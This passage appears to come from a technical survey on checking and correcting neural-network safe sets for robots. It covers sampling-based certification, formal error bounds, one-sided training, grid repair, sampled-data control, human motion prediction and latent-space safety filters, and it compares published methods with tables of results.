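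Random samples almost never fall exactly on the centre line, so the error measured at them would be zero. A smooth network cannot reproduce the kink in W, but it can round it off within a strip 1 centimetre wide. If the samples cover a valley 4 metres wide, only one in 400 falls in the strip, and the average error in the equation is below 0.0025 m/s, even though the value above the centre line is wrong by about a metre.

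Jang and Xiao prove that this bias is general for avoidance problems without disturbances. If a reasonably smooth function has the right final values and satisfies the equation at almost every state, it is never below the true value function. Real networks fit the equation imperfectly, so they also make overly cautious errors, but a better fit does not remove the optimistic ones.

#### Testing for false-safe states

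To see how often this happens, Jang and Xiao retrained several published methods for a simulated car that drives at constant speed among round obstacles. The car has three state variables, few enough to compute the true safe set on a grid. In the table, *recovery* is the share of the true safe set that a network labels safe. The collision rate is the share of simulated drives that hit something despite starting in a state the network labelled safe and using the network's own safety controller. Both columns cover nine obstacle arrangements.

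| Method | Recovery | Highest collision rate | False-safe states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derajić's barrier network for stationary obstacles | 98.8–100% | 2.7% | In every scene |
| OCR, a filter developed for four-legged robots | 99.2–100% | 1.1% | In every scene |
| HJRNO, trained on grid solutions | 98.0–99.8% | 14.6% | In every scene |
| DeepReach with obstacle positions as inputs | 94.4–99.9% | 0.6% | In all arrangements with several obstacles |
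| Jang and Xiao's method | 96.7–99.9% | 0% | None found |

The first two methods recognised nearly the whole safe set but still led to collisions, so a high recovery rate does not show that a method is safe. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and the test was a task the original networks were not designed for. They are therefore weak evidence of how well Derajić's filter or OCR works on its own robot.

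Jang and Xiao's network also subtracts a correction from the margin. Their loss favours labelling more states safe and penalises the network wherever the rate term is negative, rather than requiring the equation to hold exactly. If a function never exceeds the margin and its rate term is never negative at the states it labels safe, then all those states are in the true safe set. The training program also searches for the worst violations and trains the network on them again.

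The network satisfies the second condition only approximately, so the method gives no formal guarantee. The method also doesn't model disturbances. When more than six obstacles were nearby, the program merged some of them into larger ones, and the network classified only 86 to 94 per cent of the safe set as safe. In one of these crowded scenes, it also classified some unsafe states as safe, at inputs outside the range used in training. A check during operation can detect such inputs, and engineers can certify or repair a network after training.

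A ten-variable quadrotor is too large for a grid, so Jang and Xiao used a reference set of states from which at least one of about 1,000 sampled command sequences avoided every obstacle for a second. They compared their method with a separate DeepReach network trained for each room:

| Room | DeepReach: recovery | DeepReach: collisions | Jang and Xiao: recovery | Jang and Xiao: collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
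| Few obstacles | 100% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.004% |
| Many obstacles | 99.7% | 0.29% | 79.3% | 0.16% |
| Nine times the area | 99.8% | 13.2% | 96.4% | 0.025% |

In the largest room, DeepReach was trained for only as long as in the smaller ones. Even so, 99.3 per cent of the states it classified as safe were in the reference set, meaning that a safe command sequence existed for them. But 13 per cent of the flights using its controller had collisions. The controller chooses commands from the slope of V, and the network's estimate of that slope can point the wrong way even when the network classifies almost every state correctly.

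## Checking and correcting a learned safe set

Engineers usually have no exact solution to compare a trained value function with. They can still test it in simulation by starting the robot in states that the function labels safe, running the learned safety controller and recording whether it keeps the robot safe.

Some designers instead choose a safety margin by judgement. NeHMO, a multi-arm planner by Chen and colleagues, requires the network's value to exceed 0.05 at the end of each plan, but some collisions still occurred.

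### Counting failures in simulation

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe a check that an engineer can carry out in five steps:

1. Choose a threshold δ and draw N states at random from those where the network's value is at least δ.
2. From each state, simulate the learned safety controller over the whole time horizon.
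3. Count the runs that fail, k.
4. Calculate an upper limit ε on the share of states in the set that fail.
5. If ε is too large, raise δ and repeat with new states.

For the fourth step, the engineer picks a small probability β and finds the smallest ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if a share ε of the states fail. With confidence 1 − β, the true share is therefore at most ε.

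If no run fails, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN). It is then enough to take

ε = ln(1/β)/N

With β = 0.001 and N = 10,000, this gives 6.9/10,000, or about 0.07 per cent. A few failures do not ruin the result:

| Failures in 10,000 runs | Observed failure rate | Upper limit at 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.24% |
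| 100 | 1.00% | 1.35% |

With no failures, raising the confidence by lowering β from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁶ requires only about five times as many runs, while making the limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

Trying several thresholds gives a bad set more chances to pass by luck. The engineer can correct for this by dividing β by the number of thresholds. With 30 thresholds, the limit for 10,000 runs without a failure rises from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent.

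### What a passed check covers

The limit applies to the share of states that fail under the chosen sampling distribution. A robot does not visit states at random, however, and a safety filter switches controllers at the edge of the set.

A robot can enter a false-safe region repeatedly even when that region is a tiny share of the safe set. For the vertical quadrotor with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², the safe set has an area of about 21 on the plot of height (in metres) against speed (in metres per second). In that plot, 0.07 per cent of the safe set is an area of about 0.015, enough for a false-safe patch 7 centimetres high that covers every descent speed between 2.0 and 2.2 m/s. A learner that always descends at a speed in that range would enter the patch each time it came down to that height.

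Jang and Xiao's simulations follow this pattern. In rooms with few obstacles, their ten-variable quadrotor collided in 0.01 per cent of runs from random states labelled safe, but in about 0.3 per cent of those that began within half a metre of an obstacle. An engineer should therefore also sample states near the edge, or states where the filter took over in earlier simulations, and report those results separately.

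The check also covers only the disturbances in the simulation. Random gusts are rarely the worst possible for a whole flight, and a network's estimate of the worst gust may be wrong. Lin and Bansal's examples have no disturbance. More samples will not reveal an error in the simulator's model of the motors.

### Choosing the threshold

The 2023 paper derives the check in two ways. *Scenario optimisation* replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with one on N random cases, and lets the engineer discard k of them with a known loss of confidence. Conformal prediction, which ranks past errors, shows that, over repeated samples, the safe share follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Lin and Bansal proved that the two methods lead to the same inequality.

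Their main example is the problem with three vehicles and nine state variables on which Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal accepted only thresholds at which no sampled state failed. It labelled 56 per cent of the state space safe, with at most 0.001 per cent of those states failing. Accepting some sampled failures raised the share labelled safe to 81 per cent and the limit on failures to 0.026 per cent.

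A single threshold removes safe states everywhere to exclude unsafe ones in a few places. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network on simulated outcomes. The new target for each state is the lowest margin the learned controller reached from it. The controller stays the same, but the labels describe its performance more accurately. Training weights optimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as cautious ones, so it concentrates on states wrongly labeled safe.

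The table shows the share of the state space that passed the check with at most 0.01 per cent of states failing:

| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing, 6 variables | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0% | 19% |

In the last case, the original labels were useless at this level of safety even though the controller was safe from many states. The engineer has to check the new labels on new samples, because the network has already been fitted to the old samples.

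### Certifying many levels for a new obstacle map

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) makes the check fast enough to repeat whenever a robot discovers an obstacle. The robot has three state variables. From every point on its route, it must be able to reach one of several known refuges within 8 seconds without hitting anything. Each refuge is a disc with a radius of 2 metres.

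Their network is a *Fourier neural operator*, which takes a function as input, here the obstacle map, and returns another function, the value at every state and time. It therefore accepts any number of obstacles. They trained it on 250 maps they had solved on a grid.

#### Covering every disturbance with one simulation

Each test run simulates the robot without disturbances but demands extra clearance. The robot moves at up to v = 1 m/s. The disturbance can push it sideways at up to d = 0.028 m/s and turn it at up to q = 0.01 radians per second. After t seconds it can be no further from its undisturbed path than

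r(t) = d·t + ½·v·q·t²

The first term comes from the sideways push, and the second from the heading error, which grows to q·t and carries the robot off course at up to v·q·t. The result is 0.19 metres after 4 seconds and 0.55 metres after 8.

The distance to an obstacle changes by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves. A run therefore counts as safe only if the undisturbed robot clears every obstacle by more than r(t) and ends more than r(t) inside the refuge. A robot that repeats the same commands will then succeed despite any disturbance within the bound. The required clearance keeps growing because the robot does not correct its course, but a tracking controller could keep it smaller.

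#### Two stages of testing

Before the robot moves, the program tests 41 thresholds, each on 15,000 random combinations of map and starting state. It divides a β of 10⁻⁶ among them, so all the thresholds that pass are valid at once with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The lowest threshold with at most 0.5 per cent of states failing was 1.055 metres. This fallback threshold holds on average over random maps but may be too cautious or too optimistic for a particular map.

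When a new obstacle appears, the program tests 30 lower thresholds on the actual map and allows up to 5 per cent of states to fail. States above a high threshold are also above every lower one, so one batch of 7,652 simulated runs can be used for all 30 tests. The program keeps the lowest threshold that passes, or uses the fallback if none does.

A limit of 5 per cent is a weak guarantee for a vehicle that might hurt someone. By the paper's sample-size formula, lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would require about 3.8 million runs for every new map.

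#### Results

In 4,000 simulated runs from states above the fallback threshold, with random disturbances, the robot never collided. It failed to reach a refuge in time twice. The next table compares the operator with the CPU solver OptimizedDP on 20 maps with up to 16 obstacles:

| Grid points per position axis | Network query | Certification | Exact solution | Share of true set certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
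| 64 | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.97 s | 78% |
| 128 | 0.56 s | 0.30 s | 4.1 s | 78% |
| 256 | 2.2 s | 0.87 s | 26 s | 77% |

Every certified state was in the true set. Certification causes most of the lost volume, since the uncertified network missed only 1 to 4 per cent of the true set on maps with three obstacles. States far from a refuge lose certification first because r(t) has longer to grow.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray also used the certified sets in two route planners. Missions took about 30 per cent less time than with exact sets, and the paths were about as long. The program had to use the fallback in 6 of 2,367 certifications with disturbances.

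The network's speed advantage depends on which solver it is compared with. A robot with a graphics-card solver as fast as Weekly and Bayen's might not need the network. The network would be more useful for problems with more variables, but its training data come from a grid, which limits the number of variables.

### Bounds that hold at every state

To show that a network is safe at every state, an engineer has to rule out errors between the sampled states. One way is with a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Suppose each state variable runs from 0 to 1, and the rate term of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. If the rate term is at least 0.1 at a checked point, it cannot be negative within 0.01 of that point. Points 0.02 apart then cover the whole space.

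That takes about 2,500 points with two variables but about 10¹⁷ with ten, so the method scales as poorly as a grid. A network's provable Lipschitz constants are also often much larger than its actual slopes, which increases the number of points further.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a program that reasons about formulas instead of points. They give it the network's formula and ask for any state and time at which the error in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation exceeds ε₂, or the error at the final time exceeds ε₁. If the program proves that there is none, the network's value differs from the true one by at most

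ε₁ + ε₂·(time left)

The engineer can then treat only states with at least this value as safe. If the program finds a counterexample, training continues with extra samples near it. Some counterexamples may be spurious because the program works to a finite tolerance, but its proofs are sound.

This search would catch the error in the previous section's glider example. Where a smooth network rounds off the kink above the centre line, its sideways slope is zero and it violates the equation by 1 m/s. Over a one-second horizon, the formula then allows an error of up to 1 metre, which matches the actual error.

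For avoidance problems, the bound can be extended to the learned controller, which addresses Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's objection that the bound leaves that controller uncertified. If the equation's error is at most ε₂ everywhere, the network's value can fall by at most ε₂ per second under any disturbance while the robot follows the controller. The same error limit also means that the value can exceed the present margin by at most ε₁ + ε₂·(time left). Together, these limits ensure that a robot starting with a value above the bound never fails, provided it stays in the region that the program checked and the controller reacts without delay.

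The proofs take a long time. Solanki and colleagues tested a network with only 16 neurons on a problem with two state variables:

| Bound tested | Result | Time for the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | Proved | 23 minutes |
| 0.27 | Counterexample found | 22 seconds |
| 0.27, after more training | Proved | 46 minutes |
| 0.243 | Proved | 92 minutes |
| 0.219 | Counterexample found | 4 minutes |

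Further training could not meet the last bound. The bound of 0.243 is loose, since the function that defines the starting set is only −0.5 at the set's centre. Larger networks make the formulas more complicated, so this method is not yet practical for the networks that control humanoids or robot arms.

### Training errors onto the cautious side

An engineer can also change the training so that the remaining errors are less dangerous. Jang and Xiao do this with the one-sided loss outlined in the previous section. For a network W, training minimises

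−(average of W) + ρ·(average of max{0, 0.02 − R}²)

where R is the rate at which W changes under its own best control. The program adjusts the weight ρ during training.

If W is too high by b, then R must be negative along the robot's path, and the violations must add up to at least b. An optimistic error therefore always produces violations, but the penalty can detect them only if the training samples include them.

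The program's search for the worst violations provides such samples. On two million new arrangements of obstacles, R was negative in 0.08 per cent of cases with this search and 0.22 per cent without it.

The search is manageable because distant obstacles don't affect the value. Capping the margin at a small constant leaves the safe set unchanged, and then only obstacles within the robot's travel distance plus that constant can affect the value. For the simulated car, this distance is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The network uses at most six obstacles within about that range, so it also works in rooms much larger than those used in training.

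To measure the effect of this caution, Jang and Xiao trained the same network on the ordinary equation. That version missed 0.7 per cent of the safe set, labelled some unsafe states as safe and led to collisions in up to 0.14 per cent of runs. The one-sided version missed 0.9 per cent, but in the same tests it labelled no unsafe states as safe and led to no collisions.

#### Comparing methods after a sampling check

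Jang and Xiao also applied Lin and Bansal's check to every method, allowing 0.1 per cent of states to fail. The table gives the share of the true safe set that each method labelled safe for the car among 40 obstacles:

| Method | Before the check | After the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derajić's barrier network | 98% | 44% |
| OCR | 99% | 72% |
| DeepReach with obstacle positions as inputs | 93% | 61% |
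| Jang and Xiao's method | 88% | 90% |
| Exact solution on a grid | 100% | 94% |

One figure is higher after the check because the second column covers only two of the scenes. The grid solution also lost some volume because its set reaches the true edge, where small errors in the simulated controller cause collisions.

The results for the ten-variable quadrotor were less one-sided. It flew among spheres between a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart and could tilt by at most 10°. The next table compares Jang and Xiao's method with the version of DeepReach that takes obstacle positions as inputs. Recovery is measured against the sampled reference set described in the previous section, and the last column gives the share of all states still labelled safe after a sampling check.

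| Room | Method | Recovery | Collisions | Labelled safe after the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few obstacles | DeepReach | 99.8% | 0.11% | 92% |
| Few obstacles | Jang and Xiao | 99.6% | 0.010% | 89% |
| Many obstacles | DeepReach | 98.8% | 0.49% | 61% |
| Many obstacles | Jang and Xiao | 85.8% | 0.13% | 50% |
| Nine times the area | DeepReach | 98.0% | 0.16% | 69% |
| Nine times the area | Jang and Xiao | 96.9% | 0.021% | 78% |

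One-sided training reduced collisions in every room, but after the check it left more usable space only in the largest room. Recovery is low among many obstacles, again because nearby obstacles are merged into larger ones.

Jang and Xiao also made the penalty stricter by reducing the target share of violations from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, and collisions fell by a factor of 2.5 to 15, depending on the room.

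### Repairing the function while the robot moves

If a problem is small enough to solve on a grid, an engineer can use a learned function as a warm start for the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, which then corrects it. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* presents three ways to do this, all of which can run during operation.

*RefineCBF* lowers the learned function to the margin l wherever it exceeds l, then updates the whole grid until the values converge. The final set is safe, apart from grid error, and can include safe states that the network had excluded. But before the values converge, the set may expand into unsafe states.

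A two-phase version prevents this. It first allows values only to fall until the remaining set is safe, then lets the set grow. The paper proves that the number of false-safe states never increases while the environment stays the same.

*HJ-Patch* also only allows values to fall, but it saves time by updating only grid points near the edge of the set. After each step it keeps the points whose values have just dropped, adds their neighbours and ignores the rest. When no points remain, it has found the largest safe set inside the one it started with. It suits a network with a few small errors, but it cannot recover space that the network wrongly labelled unsafe or add space when an obstacle disappears.

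In simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered two obstacles as it drove. Combining a separate value function for each obstacle led to collisions. Solving the whole problem again from the start took too long and also led to collisions. RefineCBF was fast enough only on a graphics card. HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 runs. The paper suggests that a communication delay may have caused the one collision.

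The team then tested RefineCBF on real robots, comparing it with a version that did not receive news of the change:

| Test | With updates | Without updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot, block falls across its path | Reached the goal in a representative run; 5 trials gave consistent results | Collided |
| Quadcopter, obstacle hidden behind another | Safe in 10 of 10 | Collided in 10 of 10 |
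| Quadcopter, fan in a narrow passage | Safe in 9 of 10 | Collided in 10 of 10 |

The fan test used the two-phase version. In the hidden-obstacle test, the values settled again in less than 2 seconds. These tests show that updating helps, but not that it is better than other ways of reacting to a change. The sensors were simulated, and the team had measured the fan's effect in advance.

Like any recomputation of a safe set, repair may come too late if the robot is already in a state that has become unsafe. Repair during operation has also been limited to models with at most four state variables, so it is not available for the ten-variable quadrotor unless the quadrotor's model can be split into groups of variables.

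### Choosing a check

For systems with up to four variables, repair on a grid gives the strongest practical result. For larger systems, an engineer can combine one-sided training with a sampling check, which doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The times below come from different computers and problems.

| Method | Strength of the claim | Volume lost | Time | Largest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
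| Sampling check (Lin and Bansal) | At most a chosen share of states fail in simulation | Depends on the worst errors; sometimes everything | Thousands to millions of simulated runs | 9 variables; 10 in Jang and Xiao's tests |
| Many levels at once (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray) | At most 5% of states fail, for any disturbance within the bound | About 22% | 0.2 to 0.9 s per map, plus the network query | 3 variables |
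| Formal error bound (Solanki and colleagues) | Every state in the checked region | All states with values below the proved bound | Up to 92 minutes per proof | 2 variables, 16 neurons |
| One-sided training (Jang and Xiao) | No proof; few or no errors in tests | 0.1 to 14% in most tests | 5.2 hours of training for the car, then milliseconds | 10 variables |
| Repair on a grid | Every state, apart from grid error, once the values settle | Little with RefineCBF; HJ-Patch cannot regain space | Under 2 s in the hidden-obstacle test | 4 variables during operation |

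## Carrying the guarantee to a real robot

The checks in the last section compare a learned safe set with a model of the robot, so they cannot detect differences between the model and the real robot. A wrong disturbance bound, a network that labels unsafe states safe, or a sensor with too short a range can each void the guarantee. A real robot also updates its commands at intervals, has to estimate its own position, shares its space with people, and can fail in ways that cannot be measured as a distance.

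### Commands that last an interval

A robot's computer holds each command until the next sensor reading, so a filter may react too late, as the earlier example with 100 readings a second showed. If readings come only every 100 milliseconds, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 metres before the computer can react. Mitchell (2016) points out that a discrete-time model doesn't solve this problem because it leaves out what the vehicle does between readings.

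The 0.2 metres understates the danger, because the vehicle may also gain speed. Suppose the example quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s when the learner turns the motors off for one whole interval, against the worst disturbance:

| Time between readings | Distance fallen in one interval | Height needed to stop afterwards, measured from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 m |
| 10 ms | 0.02 m | 0.66 m |
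| 50 ms | 0.11 m | 1.05 m |
| 100 ms | 0.26 m | 1.66 m |

At ten readings a second, the filter has to start restricting the learner more than a metre above the edge of the safe set.

*Sampled-data reachability* builds the interval into the computation. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, proceed as follows:

1. Start with the constraint set.
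2. Keep only the states from which some single command, held for one interval, keeps the vehicle in the set throughout, whatever the disturbance does.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until it stops changing. It may never do so, in which case the guarantee covers only as many intervals as the program has computed.
4. Within the final set, find the *free set*, where every command keeps the vehicle in the final set for one interval.

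When the vehicle is in the free set, the filter passes any command. Elsewhere in the final set, it passes only commands that keep the vehicle in that set. For the falling quadrotor at ten readings a second, the free set begins at 1.66 metres and the final set at about 0.57 metres. The extra computation is modest, since Mitchell and colleagues needed only three to seven sample commands in their examples, and the program can process each one separately.

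The method can be too cautious. In one example, a vehicle descends a slanting corridor that bends into a vertical one, and each command lasts 2 seconds. The vehicle has to stop steering sideways at the bend, so it stays safe only if a new command is due at about that time. Some starting points give the right timing and are safe forever, but the method discards them because it requires the vehicle to be in the smaller set throughout the interval, even though being there at the end would be enough.

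Dabadie, Kaynama and Tomlin tested the approach on two wheeled robots in *A Practical Reachability-Based Collision Avoidance Algorithm for Sampled-Data Systems*. A person drove one robot towards the other, which had to keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. Both moved at up to 0.15 m/s, and the evading robot chose a new turn rate once a second, so the gap could close by 0.3 metres between decisions. Computing the unsafe set took about 15 minutes, and the stored tables used 8 megabytes. The robots' centres stayed at least 0.8 metres apart in the run they report.

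The evading robot also used a threshold of 0.5 metres to cover measurement noise, delays and numerical error. Dabadie and colleagues chose that figure by experiment, so the proof accounts for sampling but not for these other errors.

Barrier functions need a similar correction. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin that grows in proportion to the sampling interval. Delays in sensing or in the motors lengthen the time before a new command takes effect. With a 50-millisecond delay on top of a 100-millisecond interval, a vehicle at 2 m/s can travel 0.3 metres in that time.

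### When the robot has to estimate its state

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) treats the effect of sampling as an error in the measured state, because the controller acts on the last reading until the next one arrives. Real sensors also add errors. Much of the early flight work avoided this problem by using motion-capture cameras, but a robot in an ordinary building must rely on its own cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors.

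An estimation error can make the robot too cautious, which is safe, or not cautious enough, which is not. One remedy is to raise the filter's switching threshold. If the value function changes by at most K per unit of error in the state, an error of ε can make the safety margin look at most K·ε larger than it is. Dabadie and colleagues used this argument to account for the distance between the measured state and the nearest grid point.

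For the quadrotor falling at 2 m/s, errors of 5 centimetres in the estimated height and 0.1 m/s in the estimated speed can make the true margin 0.05 + (2.1² − 2²)/7 = 0.11 metres smaller than the estimated one. Errors of 0.3 metres and 0.3 m/s can make it 0.48 metres smaller, which is about a sixth of the height of a 2.8-metre-high room.

A planner needs two corrections. The tracking controller keeps the *estimated* position close to the plan, so the planner has to add the largest estimation error e to the tracking error bound. The bound itself also grows, because a drifting estimate looks to the controller like a drifting vehicle. If the estimation error can change at up to ρ metres per second, the bound for the vehicle on a line becomes

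(b + d + ρ)²/a + e

With the earlier values of b = 0.5 m/s, d = 0.1 m/s and a = 2 m/s², adding ρ = 0.2 m/s and e = 0.05 m roughly doubles the margin, from 0.18 to 0.37 metres.

The formula fails if the estimate jumps, for example when a camera loses its reference points and then finds them again. Such sudden errors were among the main causes of failure in Ho and colleagues' outdoor flights. Many estimators also provide only probabilities, with no hard limit on the error, so a guarantee that uses them can be at most probabilistic.

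### People who may walk anywhere

The cautious way to plan around a person is to treat them as a disturbance that may walk in any direction at any moment, but this can leave the robot with no safe move. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s in a room 3.66 metres square, where a person walks at about 1 m/s. From the middle of the room, the person could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds. The quadcopter may not fly over the person's head, so a person chasing it would always catch it, and the worst-case safe set is empty.

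A mild relaxation limits how quickly the other party can change speed. In simulations by Dabadie and colleagues, this reduced the evading robot's steering effort by about a quarter. But people can change direction almost instantly, so the robot also needs to predict where they are going.

#### Measuring confidence in the prediction

Fisac and colleagues assume that a person usually takes a direct route to a goal. The probability of each possible step is proportional to

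exp(β·Q), where Q = −(length of the step) − (distance then left to the goal)

The number β expresses how far the robot should trust this model. Suppose a person 5 metres from the goal takes a one-metre step in one of four directions:

| Step | β = 0.05 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the goal | 26% | over 99.9% |
| Left | 25% | 0.002% |
| Right | 25% | 0.002% |
| Away from the goal | 24% | almost 0 |

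The robot updates its belief about β after each observed step, using Bayes' rule. If it starts by treating these two values as equally likely, one step towards the goal raises the probability of β = 10 to 79 per cent, and a second raises it to about 94 per cent. If the first step is to the side instead, the probability falls to less than 0.01 per cent. The robot loses confidence much faster than it gains it, which is safer than the reverse. The real system compares about ten values and gradually discounts old observations.

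The planner combines this prediction with FaSTrack. For each planned position, it adds up the probability that the person will be close enough at that moment to hit the quadcopter anywhere within its tracking error bound. It rejects the position if the total exceeds 1 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed about equally. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the robot stayed farther from them and reached its goal sooner with the adaptive method. When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the robot reached its goal several seconds sooner with the adaptive method. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person.

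#### What kind of guarantee remains

The tracking error bound still covers the worst case, but the accuracy of the collision probability depends on the accuracy of the prediction. The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately. If ten moments each carry a 1 per cent risk, the risk for the whole plan could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. Replanning helps in practice, but it does not guarantee a 1 per cent limit for the whole flight.

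Low confidence is also less cautious than it sounds. With β near zero, the model predicts that the person will wander at random. In the four-direction example, such a person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of taking five steps in a row in a given direction. That is below the planner's limit, so the robot could plan to cross a spot that a person 5 metres away is walking steadily towards and will reach in five seconds. The robot would correct the plan as the person approached, provided it still had room to move aside.

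Researchers are still developing the method. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses special hardware to speed up the predictions.

### Failures that no distance describes

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them. It is hard to express this failure as a distance, or to write equations for how the bag and its contents move. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn both the failure condition and the dynamics from camera images.

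Their method starts with a *world model*, a pair of networks trained on recordings of the robot. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. The other predicts how z will change after a given command. A third network, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin l(z), which is negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the value function

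V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of the average of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. The training adds the discount factor described earlier. The robot can thus learn to avoid spills without causing more of them, although the recordings must include some.

This formula uses the average value instead of the worst case. If a command leads to a value of +0.5 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is +0.35 and the command looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, which is to take the worst of several predictions.

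#### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, so that the correct answer could be computed on a grid. The image-based filter wrongly labelled 0.3 per cent of states as safe, compared with 1.1 per cent for a learned filter that knew the true state. Despite this lower error rate, its safety controller kept the car safe from slightly fewer starting points, 240 out of 250 compared with 246.

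In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others. It could push and tilt the neighbouring blocks but not knock them over. The table gives the results of 50 attempts:

| Controller | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, looser limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Same, stricter limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
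| Latent-space filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In a separate recording, the value function indicated that failure was unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. They had visibly fallen by step 28. This early warning is the main benefit of computing reachability instead of only recognising failures. Even so, one attempt in five ended with a fallen block.

The real arm handled an open bag of Skittles. Its world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm deliberately spilled sweets. A controller trained to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Only one sweet fell in three of those four attempts. The filter didn't noticeably interfere with a controller that already lifted the bag well. It stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards but allowed gentler movements.

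#### Unfamiliar bags

The same filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table was covered with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

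In the simulated car, by contrast, a gap in the data made the filter too cautious. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. An engineer may therefore not know in advance whether missing data will make a learned filter too cautious or too bold.

### Putting a number on the world model's errors

Later work has added ways to detect unfamiliar inputs and to calibrate the filter with conformal prediction, according to Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*. Their own method, SLS², replaces the filter with a planner that allows for the world model's errors. It takes four steps:

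1. Run the world model on recordings kept out of its training, and measure how far each prediction is from what happened next.
2. Use conformal prediction to find an error region large enough to contain the next error with a chosen probability.
3. Plan a short sequence of commands together with a feedback controller, and compute the tube of latent states that the errors could produce. The whole tube must avoid states that a separate, calibrated network classifies as failures.
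4. Keep the tube within the region where most of the recorded latent states lie, so that the plan does not depend on predictions about unfamiliar situations.

If the error at each of T steps has a probability of at most δ/T of falling outside its region, all T errors stay inside their regions with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a ten-step plan and a δ of 10 per cent, each region must contain its error at least 99 per cent of the time. By the theorem, the latent state then stays in the tube for the whole plan with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

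#### Results in simulation

The table shows how often each method reached the goal without violating the constraint, in about 35 trials per task:

| Task | SLS² | Same planner without the tube | Latent-space filter | No constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-jointed arm, forbidden joint angles | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
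| Two arms moving a rope over a hump | 89% | 61% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison that uses the same planner is the most informative, because only the tube differs. The latent-space filter's poor results are weaker evidence, because Nath and colleagues built and trained that version themselves for tasks its inventors had not tried.

#### How far the proof reaches

The theorem assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones. But a planner chooses the route, and may favour places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. Step 4 limits this risk but does not remove it.

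The strength of the guarantee also depends on the chosen probabilities. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted error rate at 40 per cent, so the guaranteed success rate is at most 60 per cent, although the rope cleared the hump in every trial. Even a 99 per cent guarantee per step weakens over a longer task. Adding the 1 per cent failure probabilities over 80 steps allows a failure rate of up to 80 per cent. The network that recognises failures adds its own error rate.

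The team has not yet applied the proof to a real robot either. They did move a real rope with two robot arms, but that version of the planner had neither tubes nor safety constraints. In simulation, the full method needed 0.65 seconds to plan each step of the rope task, while the recordings were spaced 0.05 seconds apart. A simulator can be paused during planning, but a moving robot would have to plan much faster or stop between steps.

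### Is a guarantee about a learned model worth anything?

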